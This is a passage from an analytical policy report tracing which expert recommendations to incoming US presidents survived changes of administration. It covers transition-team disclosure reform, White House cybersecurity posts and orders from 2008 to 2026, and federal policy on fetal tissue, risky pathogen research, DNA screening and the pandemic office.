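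Openly partisan advice has a claim to legitimacy because voters choose presidents partly for their agendas, and somebody has to turn an agenda into orders. Heritage published Project 2025 with its contributors' names more than a year before the election, so voters could read it and reject it. The America First Policy Institute's draft orders were just as partisan, but almost no outsiders could examine them until Trump had signed something similar. American law generally does not require think tanks to name their donors, so readers may not be able to find out who paid for even a published draft.

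The Justice Department defended secrecy in 1988, arguing that officials would give transition teams less candid advice if it could become public. That is a good reason to protect a civil servant's warning about a failing programme, but a much weaker reason to protect a clause that a company's lawyer wrote about the company's own market. The cases for secrecy and disclosure conflict less than the quarrel over RAND suggests, because a government can take advice from people with a stake in the outcome and still publish their names, their funders and the passages they supplied.

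### What reformers propose, and where the proposals stand

The amendments that the Center for Presidential Transition proposed in November 2025 would stop disclosure from depending on GSA's services. Every team would have to:

- name its agency reviewers by the day after the election, and before they receive access;
- name donors above a set amount, with each donor's total, at dates such as 1 November and 1 March;
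- publish its spending within 30 days of the inauguration;
- publish a separate ethics plan by 1 October.

The centre also wants to raise the donation limit to about $14,000, roughly what $5,000 in 1988 is worth now, and to increase public funding.

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because shutting out a team that breaks them would leave the next president unprepared, and the centre wants enforcement to be "reasonably flexible". Its alternative, under which an agency would admit a reviewer only after the team had published that person's name, looks more practical because the penalty would fall on one person at a time. The dates for disclosing donors are less satisfactory, because gifts made after the election might not become public until March, weeks after the president had signed the first orders. None of the amendments would require a team to disclose who wrote a memo or a draft order.

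Zoffer goes further, proposing full public funding with a ban on private money, mandatory record-keeping, an inspector general for each transition, and treating transition members as "special government employees", a category of temporary official with somewhat looser ethics rules. Public funding would have to grow considerably, because the roughly $7.2 million available to the incoming team in 2024–25 was only about half of what Trump's team spent.

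Congress has not passed even a modest reform. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced bill S. 3654 in January 2024, with an endorsement from the Partnership for Public Service (Office of Senator Gary Peters). It would have required agencies to finish their briefing materials by 15 October, given candidates advice on cybersecurity and required an independent review after each transition. It would have cost less than $500,000 over five years, and a committee approved it 9 to 3. The section-by-section summary in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Agency Preparation for Transitions Act of 2024* (2024) does not mention donors or the names of transition staff, so the bill would not have closed the gap that Trump's team used.

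The bill's last recorded action came on 19 December 2024, according to CongressDocket's *Agency Preparation for Transitions Act of 2024* (2024), and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill does not seem to have been reintroduced, and there is no sign that Congress has taken up the centre's amendments. Under current law, the team that wins in 2028 can decline GSA's help and keep its donors secret.

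## Which cybersecurity recommendations outlasted the president who took them up?

Cybersecurity has an unusually long public record of advice to new presidents. Several commissions have published recommendations under their own names and later checked what happened to them, so outsiders can follow a single proposal through several administrations. The secrecy of the 2024–25 transition makes most of the recent advice much harder to trace.

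In August 2007, after a series of damaging intrusions into American networks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set up a commission to advise the winner of the next presidential election. Its chairs were two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Michael McCaul, along with Scott Charney of Microsoft and a retired general, Harry Raduege. The commission's report, *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* (2008), came out in December, during Barack Obama's transition, and made 25 recommendations.

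The commission advised the new president to keep the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a partly secret programme begun by George W. Bush, which it considered a good starting point. Its members had shown their early findings to Bush's officials and believed that some had already influenced the programme.

### A senior office in the White House

The commission's most ambitious proposal on organisation was to put a senior White House official in charge of cybersecurity. Its model was American policy on weapons proliferation, where no single department is in charge and the White House coordinates them all. The official would be an assistant to the president, the highest grade of White House staff, and run a National Office for Cyberspace formed by merging two existing bodies. Agencies would need the office's approval for their cybersecurity budgets before sending them to the White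 House budget office.

Obama's sixty-day review of cybersecurity, led by the former Bush official Melissa Hathaway, ended on 29 May 2009 with the *Cyberspace Policy Review*. That day he declared the country's digital infrastructure a strategic national asset and announced a White House cybersecurity coordinator. Both steps resembled CSIS's recommendations, as CSIS later noted. But Obama had promised both in a campaign speech in July 2008, five months before the CSIS commission published anything. The commission may have helped keep those promises alive, and it had more opportunity to influence how the coordinator's job was defined.

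The Obama administration adopted CSIS's recommendation for a White House cybersecurity post in a weaker form. Howard Schmidt, a former Microsoft security chief, became coordinator in December 2009, seven months after Obama announced the post. He was a special assistant to the president, two grades below the rank CSIS had proposed, and he had no power to approve agencies' budgets.

### Why progress was slow under Obama

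CSIS's *Cybersecurity Two Years Later* (2011), the commission's review of its own results, found that the administration had received its recommendations well, but "their implementation has been mixed". Some departments had moved quickly. The Pentagon had created Cyber Command to combine its offensive and defensive work, and had agreed with the Department of Homeland Security on how the National Security Agency would help protect civilian networks. But the White House still had no national strategy, and nobody had clear responsibility for defending private networks.

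CSIS offered several explanations for the slow pace:

- Wars and the financial crisis took up the time of senior officials.
- Many people in and around the government believed that the internet would produce its own security if officials left it alone, and some internet companies lobbied against stronger measures while Hathaway's team was writing the review.
- Offices that already handled part of the subject did not want to give it up.
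- Cabinet departments had little interest in a stronger White House role, which would have reduced their independence.

In October 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that agencies had fully carried out two of the policy review's 24 recommendations and partly carried out the other 22. The two completed recommendations were to appoint the coordinator and an official for privacy and civil liberties on the National Security Council staff. Most of the partly completed ones had no milestones or plans against which GAO could judge them, so agencies could have made very little progress on them.

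Agency officials told GAO they were moving slowly because nobody had given them specific tasks. That was the coordinator's job, and the post had been empty for seven months. This explanation fits CSIS's account of rivalry between departments, since departments that disliked the idea of a strong coordinator had no reason to hurry the appointment. Some longer-term recommendations were also broad enough to need years of work.

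CSIS's assessment, like Heritage's report cards, was partly an argument for the organization's own proposals, but it set at least one test that others could check. CSIS wanted the government to require better security from companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and wrote that an absence of regulations in 2011 would mean inadequate progress. No general rules appeared. A bill to set standards failed in the Senate in 2012, and in February 2013 Obama signed an order that led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risk. The framework was far from what the commission had asked for, but it outlasted the coordinator's post.

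### Abolished in 2018, written into law in 2021

Obama's second coordinator, Michael Daniel, stayed until the end of the administration. McCaul then helped lead a second CSIS panel, which wrote an agenda for the next president, *From Awareness to Action* (2017). The panel again asked for central leadership from the White House. But it wanted fewer of the technology posts that Obama had modelled on corporate executives, calling them "only ornamental" because their holders had neither the money nor the authority to change anything.

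Donald Trump kept the coordinator's post at first and gave it to Rob Joyce, a senior official from the National Security Agency. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and abolished the post the following month, 16 months after Trump took office. Bolton's staff said that two senior directors on the National Security Council could coordinate the work. He didn't need a vote in Congress because the post had never been established in law.

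Langevin responded with a bill to create a National Office for Cyberspace, the name his commission had chosen ten years earlier. Congress did not pass the bill, but in August 2018 it used the annual defence law to set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and asked it for a new national approach to cybersecurity. The name came from an exercise in which Dwight Eisenhower's advisers compared strategies towards the Soviet Union. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the commission. Its members included Langevin and other legislators, senior officials from the agencies concerned, and outside experts.

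The Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, including the creation of a Senate-confirmed national cyber director. It then drafted bills to carry out its proposals, which most people who write agenda memos lack the resources to do. The serving members of Congress on the commission could take the drafts straight to their colleagues. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the next NDAA, the annual defence law. Trump vetoed the act over unrelated matters, including legal protections for social media companies and the renaming of military bases. Congress overrode the veto, and the act became law on 1 January 2021.

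The recommendation for a White House office had therefore returned during a presidential transition, but neither the outgoing nor the incoming president had arranged it. Joe Biden's team had planned to give cybersecurity to a new deputy national security adviser, and Anne Neuberger took that post when he took office. Biden did not nominate the first national cyber director until April 2021, when he chose Chris Inglis, a former deputy head of the National Security Agency and a member of the Solarium Commission. The Senate confirmed Inglis in June, and his office had very little money until Congress provided $21 million that November. Without the law, Biden might well have relied on Neuberger alone.

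### The office in 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director still exists under Trump, so by the usual test the recommendation to create it has lasted. The Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, as the third director in August 2025. His office oversaw a seven-page national cyber strategy, which the White House released in March 2026, and had a part in the administration's order on AI.

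The office remains weaker than the one CSIS designed. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, a review of the Solarium Commission's recommendations, Ma (2025) concluded that the director is good at bringing agencies together but cannot enforce decisions. The office can review agencies' budget submissions, but it cannot move money between departments or settle conflicts between their regulations. Ma recommended that Trump grant some of the missing powers by executive order. CSIS asked for power over agencies' budgets in 2008, so the main point of dispute has changed little in 17 years.

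Cairncross left the government in November 2026. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported that he had lost favour in disputes with other officials over AI security. According to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, Trump's chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had reportedly pushed for Cairncross's departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Cairncross also wanted to give Trump time to have a successor confirmed before Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

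Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director, then decided within days to nominate her for the permanent post. Federal law generally bars a nominee for a vacant post from filling it in the meantime, which may be why Trump then turned to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton, who also chairs the administration's senior commission on AI, will do the job until the Senate confirms Davies (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). CSIS had wanted to move a cybersecurity task force from the intelligence director into the White House office, which the intelligence director is now running temporarily.

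The law protects the post from a national security adviser who wants to abolish it, as Bolton did. It does not give the director influence with the president, and the need for Senate confirmation can leave the office without a permanent head.

### Obama's last commission and Trump's first order

The 2016 transition is the second test of outside advice. In February of that year, Obama set up the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, with 12 members from business, universities and government, four of them recommended by congressional leaders of both parties. His former national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, chaired it, and Samuel Palmisano, a former head of IBM, was vice chair. The commission's *Report on Securing and Growing the Digital Economy* (2016) came out on 1 December, addressed to both Obama and the president-elect. It contained 16 recommendations, divided into 53 action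 items.

The commission thought many of the action items should start within the new president's first 100 days. One called for a White House summit in that period to plan a public awareness campaign. Others, including a national cybersecurity strategy and the appointment of an ambassador for cybersecurity, had 180-day deadlines. The members had studied earlier reports and found some of the proposals in them unrealistic about how companies behave. They preferred incentives to regulation, which gave the new administration fewer reasons to object than the CSIS recommendations of 2008 would have.

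Trump signed his first major cybersecurity order, Executive Order 13800, on 11 May 2017, 111 days after his inauguration. The table compares the order with some of the commission's main proposals.

| Commission's proposal, December 2016 | Trump's order, May 2017 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies should manage cybersecurity risk using NIST's framework | Required, with immediate effect | Agencies' annual security reviews still follow the framework |
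| Agencies should share computer services and combine networks | Agencies to prefer shared services when buying; a report on combining networks | Report published in December 2017 |
| Government and industry should work together against large automated attacks | Commerce and Homeland Security departments to lead a joint effort | Report published in May 2018 |
| Train 100,000 new cybersecurity specialists by 2020 | An assessment of existing training, without a target | A separate workforce order in 2019, also without that target |
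| Appoint an assistant to the president for cybersecurity | Nothing | Coordinator abolished in 2018; national cyber director created in 2021 |
| Appoint an ambassador for cybersecurity within 180 days | A request for an international strategy, without an ambassador | First ambassador took office in 2022 |
| Put security labels on consumer devices | Nothing | Label approved in 2024, under Biden |
| Put cybersecurity and infrastructure protection under one agency | Nothing | Congress created that agency in 2018 |

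Trump's order adopted the proposals on how agencies should manage their own computers and turned several others into studies. It left out the new senior posts and the measures aimed at consumers. Several of the omitted proposals missed their deadlines but became policy years later, some under a president from the other party.

The commission probably deserves little credit for the order. NIST had published its framework in 2014, and many companies were already using it, so Trump's advisers did not need the commission to learn about it. An early draft of the order, which The Washington Post obtained in January 2017, mostly called for reviews of threats and weaknesses. The requirement that agencies use the framework appeared only in a later draft. If the incoming team had been working from the commission's report, the early draft would probably have included it.

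Career officials may explain the resemblance better. NIST acted as the commission's secretariat, and the departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and the Treasury lent it staff. These agencies would normally comment on a draft order about cybersecurity, so their officials could have put the same ideas into both documents.

The single agency has a clearer history. The CSIS panel of January 2017 also recommended that the new president either strengthen the Department of Homeland Security's role or create a cybersecurity agency. McCaul, who co-chaired the panel and chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, sponsored the bill that turned part of the department into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Trump signed it in November 2018. Like Langevin with the national cyber director, McCaul had helped write the advice and then spent years trying to get it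 into law, so neither proposal depended on a transition team reading a memo.

### Biden's last order and what Trump kept

Biden signed executive order 14144 on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's directives on his first day but left this one in place. On 6 June he signed executive order 14306, which amended Biden's order section by section under a title that began "Sustaining Select Efforts".

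| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold to the government | Suppliers to send CISA evidence that they develop software securely; CISA to check it and the government to publish the results | Removed; NIST to keep writing guidance, with help from industry |
| Digital identity | Agencies encouraged to accept digital identity documents from people applying for public benefits | Removed |
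| Encryption that future quantum computers cannot break | CISA to list suitable products; agencies to demand them when buying; officials to promote the standards abroad | List kept; buying rule and foreign promotion removed |
| AI for cyber defence | A trial in the energy sector and a Pentagon programme | Replaced with sharing research data and tracking flaws in AI software |
| Internet routing | Agencies and their internet providers to protect traffic from being misdirected | Kept |
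| Connected consumer devices | Government suppliers to use the new security label from January 2027 | Kept |
| Sanctions for cyberattacks | Could apply to "any person" | Limited to "any foreign person" |

Trump's staff removed most of the clauses that would have made companies prove something to the government. The White House said the software requirements put compliance checklists ahead of real security. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew a 2022 government-wide requirement for security statements from software suppliers and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The technical work that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency could do themselves mostly stayed, including a January 2030 deadline for agencies to support a newer version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

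The label for consumer devices is an exception, since it places a duty on suppliers. It may have survived because companies join the scheme voluntarily and can use the label in their marketing, whereas the software rule would have exposed their failures. Trump's first administration had also done some of the early work on security standards for connected devices.

The other exceptions have more to do with party politics than with security. Biden's clause on identity encouraged agencies to accept digital documents, but Trump's White House presented it as a mandate that would help illegal immigrants claim benefits fraudulently. It said it changed the sanctions to stop officials from using them against domestic political opponents. Obama created the sanctions in 2015, and they have survived three changes of president, with amendments.

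Some of these clauses trace back to the 2008 CSIS report. CSIS recommended security guidelines for the products the government buys, starting with software. Biden turned these into firm requirements, partly in response to a major attack on government suppliers, and Trump removed most of them. CSIS also recommended that agencies use only telecommunications carriers with secure internet protocols. Biden's clause on routing is fairly close to that, and Trump kept it.

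CSIS's proposals on online identity have done worst. It wanted strong proof of identity for access to critical infrastructure, and government-issued credentials that consumers could choose to use online. Obama's officials drafted a voluntary national strategy for online identity in 2010, which CSIS considered too weak for critical infrastructure. By 2017 the second CSIS panel judged that the strategy had "achieved little" because there was little demand for what it promoted. Biden's much narrower 2025 clause on online identity lasted less than five months.

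The drafters of both orders could have written them without reading a report from 2008. Specialists had discussed secure purchasing and better identity checks for years, and anyone writing a cybersecurity order would have come across both ideas. The comparison is more useful for showing which proposals meet resistance. Suppliers fought rules that would have let the government check their work, and an identity scheme could attract opposition from privacy advocates or, later, from critics of immigration. No comparable lobby opposed secure routing.

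### The Solarium Commission's count

The Solarium Commission has the most complete record of what became of its advice. The 2021 defence law that created the national cyber director also called for annual updates on the commission's recommendations. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021, and a successor project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, has continued the updates. The figures below are numbers of recommendations out of the original 82, converted from percentages that Ma published in October 2025.

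| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearly or partly implemented | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Little progress or serious barriers | 17 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

The number of implemented recommendations rose every year under Biden, then fell from 39 (48%) to 29 (35%) in the first year of Trump's second term. Ma called the reversal unprecedented and wrote that nearly a quarter of the implemented recommendations had lost that status, though the net loss of ten is slightly more than a quarter.

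Some of the losses came from closing or shrinking organisations. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced the end of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined different agencies' intelligence on cyberattacks. Biden's administration had re-established it, and the Solarium Commission had wanted it firmly established in law. The Trump administration also ended an advisory council that had given companies legal protection when they discussed threats with officials. Ma reported that some infrastructure operators then scaled back their contact with the government, fearing that sensitive information could become public.

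Organisations established by law have survived, but with fewer resources. CISA is the clearest example. The White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third, and the Department of Homeland Security let several CISA contracts lapse. The House Appropriations Committee approved a budget cut of only 5%. Congress also wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022, but a later reorganisation split its experts across the department and reduced its funding for helping other countries.

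A recommendation counts as "implemented" if it appears in a law or an executive order, or if the government has taken some other definitive action. This definition measures whether a policy was adopted, but the 2025 downgrades seem to depend largely on whether organisations still had the staff and money to do their work, which is closer to measuring whether a policy lasts. Part of the fall in the count could therefore come from applying a harder test than in earlier years, although the closures and cuts are real.

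Ma wrote that more than three-quarters of the commission's full list of 116 recommendations, which includes later papers, were implemented or close to it. But the accompanying chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearly or partly implemented, a total of 79, or 68%.

The project also has an interest in the result, since a falling score could help it argue for its recommendations to give CISA more money and the national cyber director more power. But CPO Magazine described the 2025 edition as a break from earlier general support for the Trump administration's policies, so hostility to Trump probably does not explain the low marks.

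CISA's leadership was still unsettled a year later. Cairncross's departure became public in November 2026. That same day, Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead the agency, refused to answer when senators asked him who had won the 2020 election. A Republican and a Democratic senator then said they would block any attempt to confirm him as part of a group of nominees before the new Senate takes over.

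## Which biotechnology policies survived a change of president?

Cybersecurity advice has mostly met resistance from companies and rival departments. Biotechnology advice also meets opposition rooted in beliefs about abortion and disputes over how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Presidents have therefore rewritten federal policy on fetal tissue, dangerous pathogens and pandemic planning several times since 1993, often when expert reports were already available.

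### Fetal tissue and embryonic stem cells

In 1988 Ronald Reagan's health department stopped funding research on transplanting fetal tissue from induced abortions into patients, and asked an outside panel for advice. Most of the panel's scientists, lawyers and ethicists concluded that the government could fund the work if clinics kept a woman's decision to have an abortion separate from any request to donate tissue. George H. W. Bush's administration rejected this advice and extended the moratorium. Bill Clinton, who agreed with the panel, lifted it on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office and about four years after the panel made its recommendation.

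Congress then wrote safeguards much like the panel's into a June 1993 law on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The law allowed but did not require NIH to support the transplant research. It also required health secretaries to consult an ethics board before refusing a scientifically approved project on ethical grounds.

Human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body, raised a similar dispute after scientists first isolated them in 1998. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo. Since 1996, Congress's annual spending laws have barred federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. Government lawyers decided in 1999 that NIH could still fund work on cells that someone else had extracted. Clinton's outside bioethics commission recommended funding the extraction too. NIH chose the narrower policy and published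 guidelines in August 2000, too late to fund any project before George W. Bush took office.

| Date | President | Instrument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | Clinton | Presidential memorandum | Lifted the fetal tissue moratorium |
| August 2001 | George W. Bush | Televised announcement | Limited funding to stem cell lines that already existed |
| March 2009 | Obama | Executive order 13505 | Removed Bush's limit |
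| June 2019 | Trump | Health department decision | Ended fetal tissue research in NIH's own laboratories; sent outside projects to an ethics board |
| April 2021 | Biden | NIH notice | Removed the 2019 restrictions |
| January 2026 | Trump | NIH notices | Ended funding for research with tissue from elective abortions; paused approval of new stem cell lines |

None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. Congress passed bills in 2006 and 2007 to overturn Bush's stem cell limit, but he vetoed both.

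Outside advice had more effect on the details of embryonic stem cell policy than on the moral decision behind it. Obama had promised during his campaign to lift Bush's limit on federal funding for the research. His order gave NIH 120 days to write new rules and told it to consider widely recognised guidelines. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had published a set in 2005 that many universities already followed.

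Trump's first administration left Obama's stem cell policy alone and acted only on fetal tissue. The ethics board it set up recommended against funding 13 of the 14 projects it considered. The notice of 22 January 2026 went further because it covered all NIH-funded research and took effect at once (Ropes & Gray, 2026). NIH published it a day before the March for Life, an annual anti-abortion demonstration in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump ends funding for research using aborted baby tissue* (2026). Clinton had lifted the moratorium on 22 January 1993, the 20th anniversary of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision on abortion.

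Project 2025 had asked the next president to restore the ethics board and close NIH's registry of approved stem cell lines. NIH did not restore the board, and on 23 January it stopped taking new submissions to the registry without closing it. The match is fairly close, but anti-abortion groups had wanted both steps for decades and the 2019 policy was an obvious model, so Project 2025 may not have been the source.

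NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave mainly scientific reasons for the ban. In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, he pointed to a sustained decline in the use of fetal tissue and to better alternatives. Newswav's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reported that NIH counted 77 projects using the tissue in 2024 and that the decline began in 2019. Trump imposed his first restrictions that year, so federal policy may have caused part of the decline that NIH then cited as a reason for the ban. The 1993 law may explain the emphasis on science, since a refusal on purely ethical grounds would have required a board.

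Researchers can still use cell lines derived from fetal tissue years ago, and NIH still funds work on the embryonic stem cell lines it had already approved. In January 2026 the agency asked the public whether newer methods could replace embryonic cells altogether (NIH, 2026). The comment period closed in April, and the pause was still in place in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of research rules for its staff.

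### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams showed that H5N1 bird flu could evolve in the laboratory to spread through the air between mammals. Scientists call research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability "gain-of-function" research, and most of it is harmless. The bird flu studies frightened people because the virus had killed roughly 60% of those known to have caught it. Supporters argued that such experiments help scientists recognise dangerous mutations and prepare vaccines. Opponents thought that an accident or misuse of the published results could start a pandemic, and that safer methods would teach as much.

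These studies and unrelated accidents in government laboratories led Obama's science office to pause funding in October 2014 for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions whose projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

The government then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee made up mostly of experts from outside government. The board reported in May 2016. On 9 January 2017, eleven days before Trump's inauguration, the White House science office told agencies to set up reviews "generally aligned" with the board's recommendations (OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017)), which is more explicit credit than officials usually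 give their advisers.

The guidance was not binding, so the new administration could have ignored it. But any agency could end its own funding pause by adopting a suitable review, which gave the health department a good reason to use the guidance. In December 2017, under Trump, the department published a framework that copied the guidance's eight tests for funding a project almost word for word (HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017)). One test was whether any safer method could answer the same question. No other agency ever published its own review process.

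Critics complained that the department reviewed too few projects and kept its reviews secret. COVID-19 made the dispute much more partisan, because NIH had helped pay for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH concluded that those experiments fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. Republicans on a House subcommittee reported in December 2024 that the pandemic virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while Democrats on the subcommittee considered a natural origin just as possible.

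Biden's science office had by then written a broader policy, released in May 2024 after another report from the biosecurity board, and institutions had a year to prepare for it. NIH published its instructions on 10 January 2025, ten days before the handover, and the policy was due to take effect on 6 May. On 5 May, Trump signed executive order 14292, which told officials to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Obama's guidance and Biden's policy reached a new president at a similar stage, but adopting Obama's guidance allowed the health department to restart research, whereas Biden's policy only added duties, and Trump wanted stricter rules of his own.

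### The list that outlived the policies

The seven-item list in the 2017 framework has lasted longer than any of the policies that contain it. It covers research that could make a pathogen more harmful, help it resist vaccines or drugs, make it spread more easily, let it infect new species or bring back an extinct one, among other outcomes. The biosecurity board proposed a very similar list in 2007, under George W. Bush, and Obama's officials used it in a 2012 policy. Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, repeated the list almost unchanged but dropped an exception for immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification.

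The order evidently drew on documents that earlier administrations had written, though it blamed the Biden administration for recklessness. It changed what happens when a project matches the list. In 2017 a match called for extra care from reviewers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which carries out the order, uses the list to define research that no federal agency may fund.

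| Question | Framework of 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisms does it cover? | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people | Any biological agent, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences" |
| What happens to the riskiest projects? | Funding possible after a review of risks and benefits | Funding prohibited |
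| Who reviews doubtful cases? | A group inside the health department | One independent body for all agencies |
| Does it exempt vaccine work and surveillance? | Yes, by name | No general exemption, but it does not ban essential medical products |
| What about research abroad? | No separate rule | No funding in countries of concern; checks on oversight elsewhere |
| What penalty can follow? | Conditions attached to a grant | Loss of funding, and up to five years without federal life-science money |

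The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the 2 September 2025 deadline set by Trump's order, and the government released it on 28 July. Meanwhile, NIH had stopped or suspended projects under a June 2025 notice. NIH then said that flagged projects would stay paused until it had written its own rules (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing those rules, 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another. The shorter period ended on 17 November 2026, and a week later Harvard Medical School still listed the NIH rules as awaited. The projects have been paused for well over a year without the system that was meant to identify the dangerous ones.

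Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some who favour tighter control feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not quantify that likelihood, which leaves a lot to judgement. An institution that judges wrongly could lose its federal funding, so many will probably avoid borderline experiments, including useful ones.

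In 2016 the biosecurity board recommended that the government oversee dangerous experiments regardless of who funds them, but this has made little progress under any president. Obama's guidance postponed the question until after a first evaluation. Trump's order required a strategy for privately funded research within 180 days, and a draft bill if officials lacked the necessary powers. The July 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money to report their privately funded work too, but it only encourages others to follow the rules and leaves wider measures to a working group. A consultancy estimated in 2023 that companies carry out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Presidents can attach conditions to grants on their own, but regulating companies that take no grants requires Congress to pass a law.

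### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Trump's May 2025 order also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework on buying made-to-order DNA. The framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that check each request against known pathogens. Biden had called for it in his 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day but left the framework in place.

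Trump's officials missed the August 2025 deadline for replacing the framework by many months. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, wrote to the White House that more than 400 days had passed without a visible replacement (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)). A new national policy has since appeared, and NIH issued instructions for it on 13 November 2026. Researchers have until July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, and until October 2027 to do the same for the machines that make it in the laboratory. Until then NIH is keeping its earlier requirements in force. The screening rule has lasted through a change of party, even though Trump cancelled the order that produced it and his officials took more than a year to replace the framework.

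### The White House pandemic office

Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. His council of science advisers, mostly from universities and companies, wrote to him in November 2016 that biodefence still lacked coordination and proposed a new body to plan and oversee it across departments (Domestic Preparedness). On 10 January 2017 Georgetown and Harvard universities held a public meeting on what the next administration should do about pandemics (One Health Commission, *Pandemic Preparedness in the Next Administration*, 2017). Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, predicted there that Trump would face a surprise outbreak.

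Obama's staff also left their successors a written playbook for responding to outbreaks. Trump's team was briefed on it, but Politico later reported that the playbook was "thrown onto a shelf", a phrase that SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) repeats.

In May 2018 John Bolton merged the health directorate into others and abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. Tim Morrison, who ran the enlarged unit, later argued that the merger had kept the expertise and reduced duplication, but many outside specialists disagreed. In November 2019 a health security commission at CSIS, the think tank behind the 2008 cybersecurity report, made restoring White House leadership on health security its first recommendation. COVID-19 appeared within weeks. Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office and brought back Beth Cameron, who had led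 it under Obama.

After one president removed the staff and the next restored them, Congress tried to make the arrangement permanent. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to advise the president and coordinate departments. It opened in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and surgeon who had just joined the National Security Council (*White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*). Goodman reported in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that its staff of about 20 ran regular meetings between agencies on threats such as bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the office's peak staff at 15.

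The meetings stopped on 20 January 2025. In February, reports that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker to run the office reassured infectious disease experts. Parker had commanded the Army's main infectious disease laboratory and had chaired the biosecurity board when it wrote its latest advice on pathogen research. But CNN found in March that the office still had no staff. By July, Parker, who was working at the National Security Council, had resigned (STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*). His departure left nobody in the White House whose only job was protecting the country from biological threats, according to Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook*.

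The office stayed empty for about a year. By August 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed Sara Brenner, who had briefly been acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, as the office's director. One biosecurity specialist works with her.

Congress wrote the office and its duties into law, but the president appoints the director without a Senate vote, and the law cannot make a president hire people or listen to them. Bolton had to announce a reorganisation in 2018, which at least drew attention. In 2025 Trump's staff could simply leave the posts empty without abolishing anything, and Congress did little more than complain. If the law had required Senate confirmation, as it does for the national cyber director, senators might have pressed for a nominee, although the cyber office's recent troubles suggest that this would not have guaranteed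 much influence.

The law did make it easier to bring the function back, because Brenner could step into an existing post without a new order. It also gave reporters and watchdog groups a standard to hold the White House to. Think Global Health, for instance, could say that the government had abandoned a legal mandate by leaving the office empty.

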